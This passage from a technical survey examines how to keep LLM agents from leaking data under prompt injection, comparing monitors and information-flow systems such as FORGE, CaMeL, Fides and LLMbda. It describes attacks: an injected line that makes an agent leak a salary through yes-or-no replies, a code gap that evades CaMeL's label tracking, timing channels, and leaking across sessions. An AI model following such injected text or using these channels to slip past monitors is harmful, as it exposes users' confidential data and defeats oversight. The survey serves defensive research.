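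| **Bounded Agents, theft of data or money** | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% | completion fell by 8.6 to 13.9 percentage points |

FORGE's figures are for GPT-4o with a prompt that repeated the user's request after tool results. AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even when FORGE blocks their tool calls. Excluding those, 0.2% of attacks succeeded, and these involved the agent's final answer, which FORGE didn't check. With a simpler defence, in which a model chose which tools to permit based on the user's request, 3.1% of attacks succeeded but the agent completed 73.4% of tasks. FORGE therefore stopped more attacks on AgentDojo than the simpler defence, but the agent completed considerably fewer tasks.

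FORGE did better on rules about approvals. Palumbo and colleagues tested it on a system of five agents that studies drug side effects and needs a supervisor's approval before it reads a US government database. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved accesses in 15 trials. With it, they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. Mean running time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds because agents had to ask for approval and try again. On simulated airline customer service, average task success across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, although one model did slightly worse. The average gain suggests that explaining a refusal can help an agent correct its mistake. The median check took well under a millisecond.

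SEAgent's perfect score is harder to interpret. One of its policies blocks writes of moderate or high sensitivity after an agent has received unverified material from outside. When Palumbo and colleagues tested a similarly strict rule on AgentDojo, the agent completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks. Ji and colleagues measured SEAgent's usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank, where it raised no false alarms on tasks with one or two tools but did on 5.13% of tasks with three or more. They switched the policies off for their tests with several agents, so those results don't show how much legitimate cooperation between agents the policies would block. Policy checks added about 3 to 6 milliseconds.

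Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into each AgentDojo run, so the result didn't depend on whether the model resisted the injection. Of 609 such attacks, 18 succeeded. Fourteen of these used the same type of action as the user's task. In the other four, the policy lacked the pair "read" and "delete".

The proof's requirement for a complete list matters in practice. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the monitor blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but removing one pair from the list let 39.9% succeed. Attacks that needed only one harmful action succeeded 60.4% of the time even with the full list, because the monitor had no combination to detect. An attacker can also evade the monitor by reading data in one session and sending it in another, since each session starts with an empty record.

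Alice's own task also requires a pair of actions that a rule against data theft would forbid, because Planner has to read company documents and send an external message. Muruaga lets whoever starts a session declare that the task needs both types of action, which removes the pair from the list. The proof then no longer covers that pair, and the pair check can't distinguish the summary Alice wants Bo to have from an email that contains the salaries.

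## Limits on purpose and use that an access check cannot express

Muruaga's pair check would do better if it also read the text of each email, because it could then distinguish the summary from a list of salaries. But any check of this kind would fail on other pairs of messages. No checker that decides only from stored facts and the requests made so far can enforce every limit on what an agent does with data it is allowed to read, unless it also refuses actions that the limit permits. This exception is needed because a checker that refuses everything enforces any such limit.

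Many limits are still enforceable under this claim. For example, a security automaton can enforce the rule "Never email an outsider after opening the staff table" because the rule refers only to requests.

### One word, two runs

Suppose Alice lets Planner read the whole staff table, on condition that its messages to Bo don't depend on the salaries. Kim earns $90,000. The Q3 report contains an injected line that tells Planner to answer Bo's next question "yes" if Kim earns more than $85,000 and "no" otherwise. Bo asks whether the summary is ready, which it is. Planner could arrive at its reply in two ways:

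| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| **Requests** | open the report, open the staff table, send Bo "yes" | open the report, open the staff table, send Bo "yes" |
| **Reason for the word** | the summary is ready | Planner follows the injected line |
| **Reply if Kim earned $80,000** | "yes" | "no" |

Alice's condition permits the reply in run A and forbids the one in run B. The argument then goes as follows:

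1. The checker computes its decision from the requests so far, including their arguments, and from stored facts.
2. The requests and the stored facts are identical in the two runs.
3. Identical inputs produce the same decision.
4. The checker therefore allows both replies or refuses both.
5. If it allows both, Bo's message can depend on Kim's salary. If it refuses both, it blocks a harmless reply.

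Storing more facts in the checker, such as its own copy of the staff table, doesn't help, because Kim's salary is $90,000 in both runs. The runs differ in what Planner would have sent if the salary had been lower, and no request records that. A checker that chose at random would still allow each reply with the same probability.

The argument applies to any system that uses only requests and stored facts. A system could also read the model's written reasoning, but that text may leave out something that affected the answer. Or it could run Planner again with altered salaries and compare the replies. A language model's output can vary by chance, so this would take many runs, and it would test only the alterations someone thought to try.

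A single "yes" reveals little, but repeated answers can reveal an exact value. If Kim earns less than $131,072, 17 yes-or-no answers, each halving the remaining range, are enough to find the salary to the dollar. Even one answer can determine whether confidential data leave the organisation, as in a workflow Zhou and Zhang describe that asks a source whether a draft has approval for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no".

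### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a similar difficulty for a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program. The program needs the data to do its job, but the customer wants to be sure it can't pass the data to the program's owner. A leak usually leaves no evidence, unlike a badly done job, which produces wrong results.

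Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups, which have close counterparts for agents:

| Channel | Lampson's example | Counterpart for Planner |
|---|---|---|
| **Storage** | the program writes a file that its owner reads later | Planner saves salaries in a memory that another session reads |
| **Legitimate** | the program encodes data in its bill, which the owner must receive | Planner chooses "yes" or "no" in its reply to Bo |
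| **Covert** | the program varies its load on the computer, and another program measures the effect | Planner varies the delay before a permitted web request |

A program can use its permission to read a file to send information. In one of Lampson's examples, the system prevents a file from being open for reading and writing at the same time. The confined program opens a file to signal 1 and closes it to signal 0, and the owner's program detects the signal by trying to open the same file.

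Total isolation would prevent leaks, but Lampson considered it impractical because the program could not call any other program, including the operating system. He proposed letting a confined program call other programs if they are trusted or also confined. Under this rule, confining Planner means confining Reader too.

Lampson proposed masking legitimate and covert channels, which means that the customer determines everything the program puts into them. For example, the customer or a trusted intermediary could calculate a bill from published prices. In Alice's case, ordinary software could send Bo a "yes" once Reader has approved the draft. Planner would no longer choose the word, but it could still affect when the reply is sent by delaying the draft.

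Lampson thought it unlikely that anyone could rigorously identify every channel that could leak information in even a moderately complex system. He suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels as an easier alternative for customers who can accept some leakage. For example, restricting the form of a service's bill could reduce a leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating the leak would be much harder.

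### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined the goal by what an observer sees, which avoids having to list the channels. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if the first group's commands have no effect on what the second group sees. To test this, take any sequence of commands w, delete those of the first group G, and compare the results for an observer u outside the group:

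```
output to u after w  =  output to u after w without G's commands
```

The equation must hold for every sequence. For a protected column, a later form is more convenient. Let T1 and T2 be any two versions of the staff table that differ only in their salaries:

```
what Bo sees when Planner reads T1  =  what Bo sees when Planner reads T2
```

Run B violates this, because a salary of $90,000 produces "yes" and one of $80,000 produces "no". The original definition allows no visible reaction to protected input, so Planner could not tell Bo that it had received the salaries. The later definition lets Planner say so if the message is the same whatever the salaries are.

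A proof of noninterference covers only the outputs in the model. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function includes everything the system gives each user, so if a model omits reply times, the proof doesn't rule out leaks through timing. They also exclude inference from permitted data, such as working out a salary from two averages.

Noninterference can be stricter than Alice wants. If she asks Planner to tell Bo the company's average salary, the message has to depend on the salary column, so noninterference would forbid it unless the policy made an exception for that figure.

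### Why noninterference isn't a rule about single runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains the general difference between such requirements and access control. It models a system as the set of all its possible runs. A trace property is a set of permitted runs, and a system satisfies it if all the system's runs are in that set. Access control is a trace property because one can check each operation in a run against the requester's permissions at that moment. The rule that a system may not write to the network after reading a file is also a trace property.

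A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, so it can compare one run with another. Noninterference needs this extra power, as three possible versions of Planner demonstrate:

| Version of Planner | Reply if Kim earns $90,000 | Reply if Kim earns $80,000 | Noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always answers "yes"** | "yes" | "yes" | holds |
| **Always answers "no"** | "no" | "no" | holds |
| **Follows the injected line** | "yes" | "no" | fails |

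No set of permitted runs can express noninterference. Such a set would have to contain both runs of the version that always answers "yes" and both runs of the version that always answers "no". Those four runs include both runs of the version that follows the injected line, so the set would also permit that version, which violates noninterference.

This result is stronger than the argument about requests because it applies even to a monitor that observes everything in a run, including the salaries.

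Clarkson and Schneider found that every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty, not a trace property. They did not state this as a general theorem about information-flow policies because the term has no universally accepted definition.

The difference also matters when developers update an agent. Removing some of a system's possible behaviours can never break a trace property, because the remaining runs were already permitted, but it can break a hyperproperty. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, chosen unpredictably, so the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A later version that always outputs the secret bit leaks it, even though the original could have produced the same output. Likewise, an updated Planner could send only messages that the old version might have sent, but choose among them by salary.

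*A temporal logic of security* (Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski, 2013) presents a logic for writing security requirements and a program that checks some of them. In this logic, an access control formula refers to one run of the system, while noninterference refers to two or more. To compare two runs, the program combines two copies of a model of the system, which squares the number of states. The method can verify a small protocol, but nobody has a comparably compact model of everything a large language model might do.

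### Purpose as part of a plan

"Use the staff table only for the summary" limits why Planner acts, and the same action can serve different purposes. Many systems handle this with labels. *PuRBAC*, an extension of role-based access control, assigns permissions to roles according to purpose. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, note that such systems assume someone already knows which actions each purpose covers. A person in the right role can also use the data for something else. De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise (2015), in *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies*, make similar criticisms of ambiguous purposes and weak enforcement, and base their alternative on temporal logic.

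Tschantz and colleagues say an action is for a purpose exactly when the agent chooses it as part of a plan to satisfy that purpose as well as possible. An action can therefore be for a purpose even if it fails.

The formal model is a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each result. A reward measures how well an action serves the purpose, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best plan has the highest expected total reward and contains no redundant actions.

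In their example, a physician may use patients' records only for treatment but also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. The X-ray is clear enough for an immediate diagnosis 90% of the time. Otherwise, the physician has to send it to the practice, whose test succeeds 80% of the time. A diagnosis has a reward of 12. An auditor could find two kinds of record:

- **The X-ray was clear, but the physician sent it anyway.** Sending it delays the diagnosis and reduces its value from 12γ to 12γ². No best plan for treatment includes this step, so the physician broke the rule.
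- **The X-ray was unclear, and the physician sent it.** The best plan for treatment includes this step, but so does a plan to earn fees for the practice. The auditor can't determine which purpose the physician had.

An audit can therefore prove that someone broke an "only for treatment" rule, but Tschantz and colleagues consider proving compliance practically impossible. For a "not for profit" rule, an audit can prove that the physician complied if the record fits no plan for profit, but it is inconclusive if the record fits one.

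Suppose Planner opens the staff table again after finishing the summary. An auditor with a good model of the task could see that this step doesn't help and flag it. But if Planner opens the table once to count staff and also notes the highest salary for another use, its record of requests looks normal.

Tschantz and colleagues tested their definition with a survey, counting 187 responses, about a hospital that may share records only for treatment. When a case worker shared a record as part of a plan to treat the patient, but the treatment failed, 95% said the worker had obeyed the policy. When the plan was to cut costs, but the treatment succeeded, 71% said the worker had broken it. This supports a definition based on plans over one based on results, though the questions mentioned the worker's plan and may have encouraged people to think about it.

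The method suits audits better than checks before each tool call. In one set of tests on a small laptop, with a model of 16,250 states, a single audit took between 4 and 70 minutes.

### Using a record but not one of its fields

In later work, Tschantz, Datta and Wing, in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, address a problem close to that of the salary column. An advertising network may look up a visitor's record but may not use the visitor's gender, which the record includes, for marketing. It can show one of three advertisements, with these rewards:

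| Advertisement | Women | Men | Average for equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| **2** | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **3** | 3 | 9 | 6 |

A network that used gender would show advertisement 1 to women and advertisement 3 to men. To find the best plan without using gender, the auditor treats records that differ only in gender as the same observation and recalculates. That plan shows advertisement 2 to everyone, so showing advertisement 1 to a woman suggests a violation.

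Tschantz and colleagues prove that an agent that actually plans in this way satisfies noninterference. An auditor can check only whether the agent's actions are consistent with such a plan, which is a weaker condition. If advertisement 2 comes in two equally good versions, the network can show one to women and the other to men. Every choice is optimal, but anyone who sees the advertisement and knows which version goes to which gender learns the visitor's gender. Planner could do the same with two equally good wordings of the summary.

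One remedy is to make the agent commit to a plan before it sees the protected information. If Planner has to finalize the wording of a message before it opens the staff table, the wording can't depend on the salaries.

### When the agent states its own purpose

A system could require Planner to give a reason with each request, such as "count staff for the Q3 summary". An ordinary rule can compare that text with a list of permitted purposes, but it checks only what Planner wrote. A model that follows an injected instruction can give a permitted reason and use the data for something else. Trusted software could instead attach the purpose from Alice's request, which would reliably identify the task but still wouldn't show what Planner did with the data.

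An auditor can test an agent's stated purpose against its actions. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that an auditor with enough authority could make an agent disclose the model it used for planning, then check whether its actions fit that account. This check would flag Planner if it said it was counting staff while requesting only the salary column, but it would not detect a false account that fit the actions.

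Poor planning also makes an agent's purpose hard to infer from its actions. An action that doesn't fit the best plan may mean that the agent had another purpose, used forbidden information, misunderstood its situation, or planned badly. An audit could flag a model for choosing an unnecessarily powerful tool, as models did in Yang and colleagues' tests, even if the model had no purpose beyond the user's request.

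### Usage control

Access control traditionally makes its decision before access begins. Park and Sandhu's usage control model, published in 2004, extends the decision over the whole period of use. It combines three kinds of requirement:

| Requirement | Meaning | Example for the staff table |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorisation** | the user's and the resource's attributes permit the use | Planner has a current grant from Alice |
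| **Obligation** | the user must do something before or during the use | Planner records which columns it needs |
| **Condition** | the surroundings must be suitable | the company's network is not under attack |

The system can check these requirements repeatedly and end the use if one no longer holds. Use can also change attributes, for example by reducing the number of times Planner may open the table again. This approach suits a resource that stays under the system's control, such as a video stream or a live database session.

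An agent's tool call returns a copy of the data. If Alice's grant ends at noon, usage control can close the database session, but the salaries remain in the model's working memory. The system can remove them only if it also controls the program that runs the model, and it would have to delete both that memory and everything Planner derived from the table.

Some obligations apply after an agent has used the data, such as deleting a copy within a day. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* distinguishes actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. A monitor can only observe the passing of a deadline. It can detect that Planner hasn't deleted the copy in time, and it can delete the copy itself if the copy is on a system it controls.

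Runs A and B would also pass the same usage-control checks, because Planner can fulfil every obligation, and every condition can hold, in both runs. Continuous checking lets the system decide more often, but the decisions still depend on requests and stored facts.

### Four replies to the argument

A monitor that can't enforce noninterference directly can enforce a stricter rule about single runs. *Enforcing Information Flow Policies via Generation of Monitors* takes this approach for Java software on smart cards, where the monitor blocks some kinds of access across security domains altogether. Any system that obeys the stricter rule also satisfies the information-flow requirement. For Planner, the corresponding rule would forbid all sending after a sensitive read. Other replies inspect what Planner sends, remove its outward channel, or track the data. Their effects on three messages to Bo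 would be:

| Reply | Harmless "yes" | "Yes" that depends on Kim's salary | Message quoting Kim's salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forbid sending after the read** | refused | refused | refused |
| **Inspect outgoing text** | sent | sent | refused if the filter recognises it |
| **Remove the outward channel** | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| **Track flows through the whole model** | refused | refused | refused |
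| **Track flows value by value** | sent if no salary affected it | refused | refused |

A rule that forbids Planner from sending anything after it reads the table blocks even headcounts, as SEAgent's similar rule does. Planner can send some messages before it opens the table, but not a summary that uses the table's data. The rule also has to cover every action an outsider can observe. If Planner may still buy one of two data sets, the seller could learn from its choice whether Kim earns more than $85,000.

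Inspection works best against copied text, since a filter could miss a salary written in words or in code. The filter could also block a harmless sales figure that happens to equal someone's salary. Limiting Planner to a fixed set of messages gives a firmer guarantee, because a choice among four messages carries at most two bits. But nine of these messages can carry up to 18 bits, which is enough to reveal Kim's exact salary in the earlier example.

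Removing the outward channel gives up much of what makes an agent useful, because Planner could no longer send mail, browse the web, buy anything or call an outside service. Alice could read the summary and send it herself. She would probably notice a list of salaries in it, but probably not a choice of words that depended on the salaries.

Of these approaches, only flow tracking can treat the two "yes" messages differently, because it records which data contributed to each value. This works only if the system keeps the relevant values separate. Once a single model has read both the draft's status and the salaries, a cautious tracker has to mark the model's answer as depending on both.

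The argument applies only to data the agent may read, so it is also a reason to have access checks. The department column is enough to produce the headcounts Alice's summary needs. If an enforcement point withholds the salary column, and Planner can't get the salaries elsewhere, its messages to Bo can't depend on them. The argument also doesn't affect the limits on recipients and total spending, because a monitor can detect a violation of either from a single run. Content filters and flow tracking also depend on access checks, since an agent that could open its own network connection could bypass both.

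## Tracking data after it has been read

Information-flow control attaches a label to data when a program reads it, copies the label to whatever the program computes from that data, and checks the label before anything leaves the system. After an access check allows Planner to open the salary column, a flow check limits where the salaries, or anything computed from them, may go.

### Labels and the check before sending

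Labels usually cover secrecy and trust. A secrecy label lists who may read the data, and a trust label records whether an outsider could have written it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies to agents a scheme that Denning published in 1976. Its labels form a lattice, in which some labels are stricter than others and any two have a join, the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Data derived from several inputs gets the join of their labels, so only people on every input's reader list may read the result, and one untrusted input makes the result untrusted.

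Suppose the company labels Planner's sources like this:

| Data | Permitted readers | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's request** | everyone | trusted |
| **Q3 report, with a page by an outsider** | Alice, Dan, Bo | untrusted |
| **Department column** | Alice, Bo | trusted |
| **Salary column** | Alice, the HR director | trusted |

Planner drafts the summary from the report and the headcounts, so the draft's permitted readers are Alice and Bo. It then adds a sentence giving the average salary. Only Alice is on all three lists, so she becomes the new draft's only permitted reader. The enforcement point in front of the mail tool compares the recipients with the label:

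```
send only if          recipients ⊆ readers(message)

first draft:          {Bo} ⊆ {Alice, Bo}    true, so Planner may send it
with average salary:  {Bo} ⊆ {Alice}        false, so the send is refused
```

The label comes from the source, so it stays the same even if Planner rounds the salary, spells it out or translates the sentence. The check therefore doesn't have to find a salary in the text.

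Costa and colleagues use trust labels for a second check, which allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. For a message, a policy can require that the decision to send it and the recipient's address both come from trusted data, but accept untrusted text in the body. Bo's address passes because it comes from Alice's request, while an address from the Q3 report would fail.

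### Why labels spread through a language model

A tracker can follow which inputs each line of an ordinary program uses, but a language model has no such lines. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) point out in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* that every token in a model's input can contribute to its output. A cautious tracker therefore has to give each output the join of all the labels in the model's context (its working memory for the task). Once Planner's model has read the salary column, even a web search for an unrelated data set counts as derived from salaries, and once it has read the Q3 report, every later decision counts as untrusted.

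Costa and colleagues tested GPT-4o agents on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark. An ordinary agent completed 93.3% of the Slack tasks. Adding labels and checks without changing how the agent worked reduced this to 20.0%, even though nobody was attacking it.

A more precise tracker would identify which parts of the context affected an answer. Costa and colleagues cite a method that looks for the messages that affected the answer and reruns the model with only those. But Kim and colleagues note that measuring influence is difficult and usually requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide.

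Most designs instead keep restricted data out of the decision-making model's context. They build on Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which a planning model chooses the tool calls but never reads untrusted data, and a quarantined model reads that data but can't call tools. Kim and colleagues' own system gives the planning agent an identifier in place of each piece of untrusted text. On AgentDojo, it raised the share of tasks completed securely from 27.84% to 55.67%, and no attacks succeeded.

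### CaMeL's interpreter

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns the whole task into a program:

1. The planning model receives Alice's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and records which sources each value depends on.
3. When the program has to make sense of free text, it passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value.
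4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the arguments against a policy.

Alice's task might become:

```
report = read_file("q3-report")
counts = count_by(read_column("staff", "department"))
draft  = quarantined_model("Summarise these", report, counts)
send_email(to="bo@partner.example", body=draft)
```

The line that an outsider planted in the report can distort the draft, but it can't add a tool call, because the planning model finished the program before the report was opened. If the planning model had written `read_table("staff")` in the second line and passed the whole table to the quarantined model, the draft would have the salary column's label, and the last line would fail. This design is less flexible because the planning model can't revise the program after seeing a result. For example, it can't read a to-do list and then decide which tools the items need.

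Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. One occurs when a program skips a step. Adapted to Kim's salary of $90,000, their example is:

```
low  = True
high = True
if kim_salary > 85000:  low  = False
if low:                 high = False
if high:                send_email("bo@partner.example", "yes")
```

The third line runs and gives `low` the salary's label. The fourth line's condition is false, so the interpreter skips the assignment and `high` stays unlabelled. The last line then appears not to depend on anything secret, and Bo gets his answer. If the salary were $80,000, he would get no email.

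Another gap is in the loop that restarts CaMeL after a failure. The loop runs outside the interpreter, so it doesn't track labels. But a secret can affect whether a check blocked the last attempt, so a program that adapts to each failure could extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

### Fides and selective inspection

Costa and colleagues' system, Fides, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns a result with a stricter label than the current context, Fides stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. For Alice's summary, the main model would ask a quarantined model to summarise the report stored in one variable, then send Bo the variable that holds the summary.

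The planning model may also inspect a variable, but then the context takes on the variable's label and later calls may fail. Fides can make these failures less likely by restricting the quarantined model's answer to a fixed form. If Planner only needs a yes-or-no answer about whether the report recommends buying another data set, the answer can be true or false. Fides records the type of the answer in its label, and a policy may allow a single untrusted bit where it would reject a paragraph, because one bit can't contain an instruction.

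The results with GPT-4o and no attacks were:

| AgentDojo setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | Fides, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Workspace** | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| **Travel** | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| **Banking** | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| **Slack** | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Fides completed some of the tasks that the checks had blocked, except in travel. There, the policy already allowed most of the tools, and GPT-4o had trouble using variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks.

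Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without checks and 21 against Fides with its checks switched off. With checks, none succeeded against either agent. This result depends on accurate labels. The team marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a company has to label its data without knowing where an attacker will write.

Fides also enforces a weaker property than noninterference, called explicit secrecy. This stops protected data from being copied to a place where an outsider can see it, but doesn't stop the outsider from inferring something about the data from the agent's choice of calls. If Planner reads a salary and then decides whether to email Bo, the email's text may contain nothing secret, but whether it arrives can still reveal something about the salary. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive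 because it would forbid almost any visible action after a sensitive read.

### LLMbda's proofs

Garby and colleagues' LLMbda is a small programming language for writing agents. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. A program can copy a conversation, use the copy to read untrusted data and then discard the copy, so programmers can build the dual-LLM pattern themselves. The model can also write code, which runs with the label of the conversation that produced it.

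LLMbda closes the skipped-step gap by stopping a program that tries to change an unlabelled conversation from inside a branch that depends on a secret. Such a stop still reveals something, since a run that ends early looks different from one that finishes. The central theorem limits how much. Take two staff tables that differ only in their salaries. Let μ1(x) and μ2(x) be the probabilities that a run with each table ends in result x, as far as Bo can see, and let d1 and d2 be the probabilities that each run fails to finish. Then

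```
½ · Σ |μ1(x) − μ2(x)|  ≤  (d1 + d2) / 2        (sum over all results x)
```

If every run finishes, the right-hand side is zero, and Bo sees each result with the same probability whatever the salaries are. If one run in ten fails to finish, whichever salary table is used, the two sets of probabilities differ by at most 0.1 in total. The proof uses an imaginary run that replaces every computation on protected data with a blank. This run can't depend on the salaries, and it reaches each visible result at least as often as either real run.

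The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that the model writes while the agent runs. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, and the interpreter they verified is the one that calls the model.

They also wrote an agent in LLMbda, called Randori, and tested it against CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori first tries out its program on artificial data, where error messages can't contain anything secret, and only then runs it on the real account. Its planning model may also endorse data, which means relabelling it from untrusted to trusted, but has to write the endorsements into the program before anything reads the data. The results for two models were:

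| Agent | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CaMeL, checks off** | 66.7% | 70.8% | 5 of 622 |
| **CaMeL, checks on** | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| **Randori** | 75.0% | 64.6% | 2 of 864 |
| **Randori without endorsement** | not reported | 54.2% | 0 of 432 |

Few attacks succeeded even with CaMeL's checks turned off, because about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs needed a tool call or file read that a program for the user's task would never contain. Planning before reading the data stops those attacks without labels.

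Randori's advantage in completed tasks is less clear than it looks in the table. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and its model can exempt data from the checks by endorsing it. With only 16 different tasks, the margins of error are also around 20 percentage points.

Both successful attacks on Randori used the same task. The user asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent endorsed the file because the user had asked it to follow it. Without endorsement, both the attack and the legitimate payment fail.

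### Planning around the labels

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that tests like these overlook a benefit of flow tracking, which is that agents need human approval less often. Many products ask a person to approve every action with consequences, whereas an agent that tracks labels needs to ask only when a check fails. The paper's system, Prudentia, builds on Fides and gives the planning model its data's labels and each tool's policies, so that the model can choose steps that will pass the checks.

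Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data as trusted instead of approving calls one at a time. If an email contains ten tasks for the agent, endorsing the email takes one decision rather than ten. However, any task hidden in the email would then be trusted too.

On AgentDojo with o3-mini, the shares of tasks completed without any human approval were:

| Agent | Completed without approval |
|---|---|
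| **Ordinary agent that asks before every action with consequences** | 24.3% |
| **The same agent with labels, asking only when a check fails** | 35.5% |
| **Fides** | 50.1% |
| **Prudentia** | 59.1% |

With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and Fides 75.7%, but Prudentia needed about half as many approvals. On WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, attackers diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals there. The users' tasks in WASP were to post a comment or vote for a post, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text.

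Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals an agent would need, but didn't involve real users. They assumed that people would approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones, so the counts don't measure how well Alice would decide.

### Remembering disclosures between tasks

Labels in CaMeL and Fides last for one task. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma et al., 2026) describes a way round this limit. Suppose an agent gives an airline Alice's passport number to check her in for a flight. The next day, she asks it to forward the airline's confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may include the passport number, but a tracker that starts afresh would label the text only as coming from the airline.

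The GAAP system logs which private items it has disclosed to which service. When the airline returns something, GAAP labels the result with every private item the airline has received, except items that a description of the tool rules out. It then checks whether Alice has allowed each item to go to her friend. If no decision is recorded, GAAP asks her and can save her answer for later tasks.

GAAP treats the model, the company that runs it and the user's prompt as untrusted. The model writes a plan in a simple language, and ordinary software tracks every value in it. When a plan branches on a condition, GAAP labels the steps on both branches, including the steps that don't run, which should prevent leaks like the one in CaMeL's interpreter. A blocked call returns an error with its own label, and the plan continues, so an outsider can't learn anything from the refusal. The model may read results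 and write a new plan, but everything in that plan gets the labels of those results.

Stanley and colleagues report that GAAP blocked every attempt to disclose private data in their tests, including attacks that worked against other recent systems, and lowered task success by at most 10%. GAAP protects only the secrecy of data, so an injected instruction could still lead the agent to delete Alice's calendar, as long as doing so disclosed nothing.

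### Who may release data

Suppose Alice wants Bo to know the average salary. The draft's label forbids it, so someone has to declassify the figure, which means adding Bo to its permitted readers. The label doesn't specify who can do this. It lists Alice as a reader, but a reader isn't necessarily entitled to add other readers, and she doesn't own the staff table. The company might reserve the decision for the HR director. Zhou and Zhang argue that the authority to approve a release has to come from a grant to the approver or from an authorised decision procedure.

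A release rule can be wrong even when every label is correct. For example, a rule that lets partners see any average over at least five salaries would let Bo work out Omar's pay by comparing two permitted averages.

Saved approvals can also be too broad. A permission in GAAP pairs an item with a recipient and doesn't record a purpose. If Alice lets GAAP send her date of birth to a travel agency for a visa application, the same permission lets GAAP send it to that agency later for a marketing survey. She can choose to allow the disclosure only once, but then GAAP has to prompt her each time.

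Prudentia has no option to declassify data in general. Kolluri and colleagues reason that whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation, so the user should approve the particular call. However, their policy for tools that send data requires only one of two conditions:

```
allow if  the decision to send came from trusted data
      or  every recipient is a permitted reader
```

The first condition treats a disclosure as intentional if no untrusted text influenced the decision. That is a reasonable defence against prompt injection, but it doesn't protect Alice if Planner misreads her request and includes the salaries. The message would still go to Bo, although he isn't a permitted reader. To prevent this, the policy has to require both conditions, which would also block disclosures that Alice intended.

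### Labels that don't travel

A label protects data only if every component that handles the data passes the label on. If Planner sends Reader the draft as plain text, Reader's software cannot detect that some sentences came from the salary column. Zhou and Zhang describe multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that text from a tool never enters the receiving planner's instructions. SPIDES, another system in their survey, carries labels from parts of a web page to the browser actions that use those parts.

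Outside services rarely accept labels. If Planner saves the draft in a hosted editor, the editor stores the text but not the label. GAAP's log restores a label when the text comes back through the agent, but it can't stop the editor from showing the draft to everyone in a shared workspace.

The system must also identify everyone who receives data from each tool call. An email reaches the mail provider as well as Bo, and a saved file reaches the storage company. GAAP identifies recipients from a description of each tool. Stanley and colleagues hope volunteers will write and review these descriptions in public. If a tool has no description, GAAP assumes that any output may contain everything the service has received. This is safe, but it means GAAP asks Alice more questions. A description that omits a recipient is worse, because GAAP never asks Alice about that recipient.

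### Gaps in the guarantee

The guarantees apply to the flows that a system tracks, and several others remain:

| Gap | Example |
|---|---|
| **Timing** | Planner waits longer before a permitted web search if Kim earns more than $85,000 |
| **Mislabelled sources** | someone exports the salaries to a file that the whole company and Bo may read |
| **Tools that forward data** | an update makes the mail tool send drafts to an outside spelling service |
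| **Data in the request** | Alice types a salary into her prompt, which GAAP treats as public |
| **False content** | an injected line makes the summary report a loss as a profit |

Costa and colleagues leave timing and the size of network messages out of their model. LLMbda's theorem also covers only what its model includes. In their tests, Garby and colleagues simulated the tools inside the language instead of using outside services that could behave unexpectedly.

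If a file is mislabelled or a tool forwards data, the tracker works correctly but on false information. CaMeL, Fides and Prudentia all assume that tools do what their developers say, so the label check would test whether Bo is one of the draft's permitted readers but would not cover the spelling service. Restricting the mail tool's network access could block the connection to that service, but that is a form of access control.

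False content can pass because the summary is allowed to depend on the report. Alice could require every source of the message to be trusted, but then Planner couldn't use anything from a report that an outsider had contributed to. If she accepts the untrusted text, the labels can show her that an outsider may have influenced the summary, but she has to check the figures herself.
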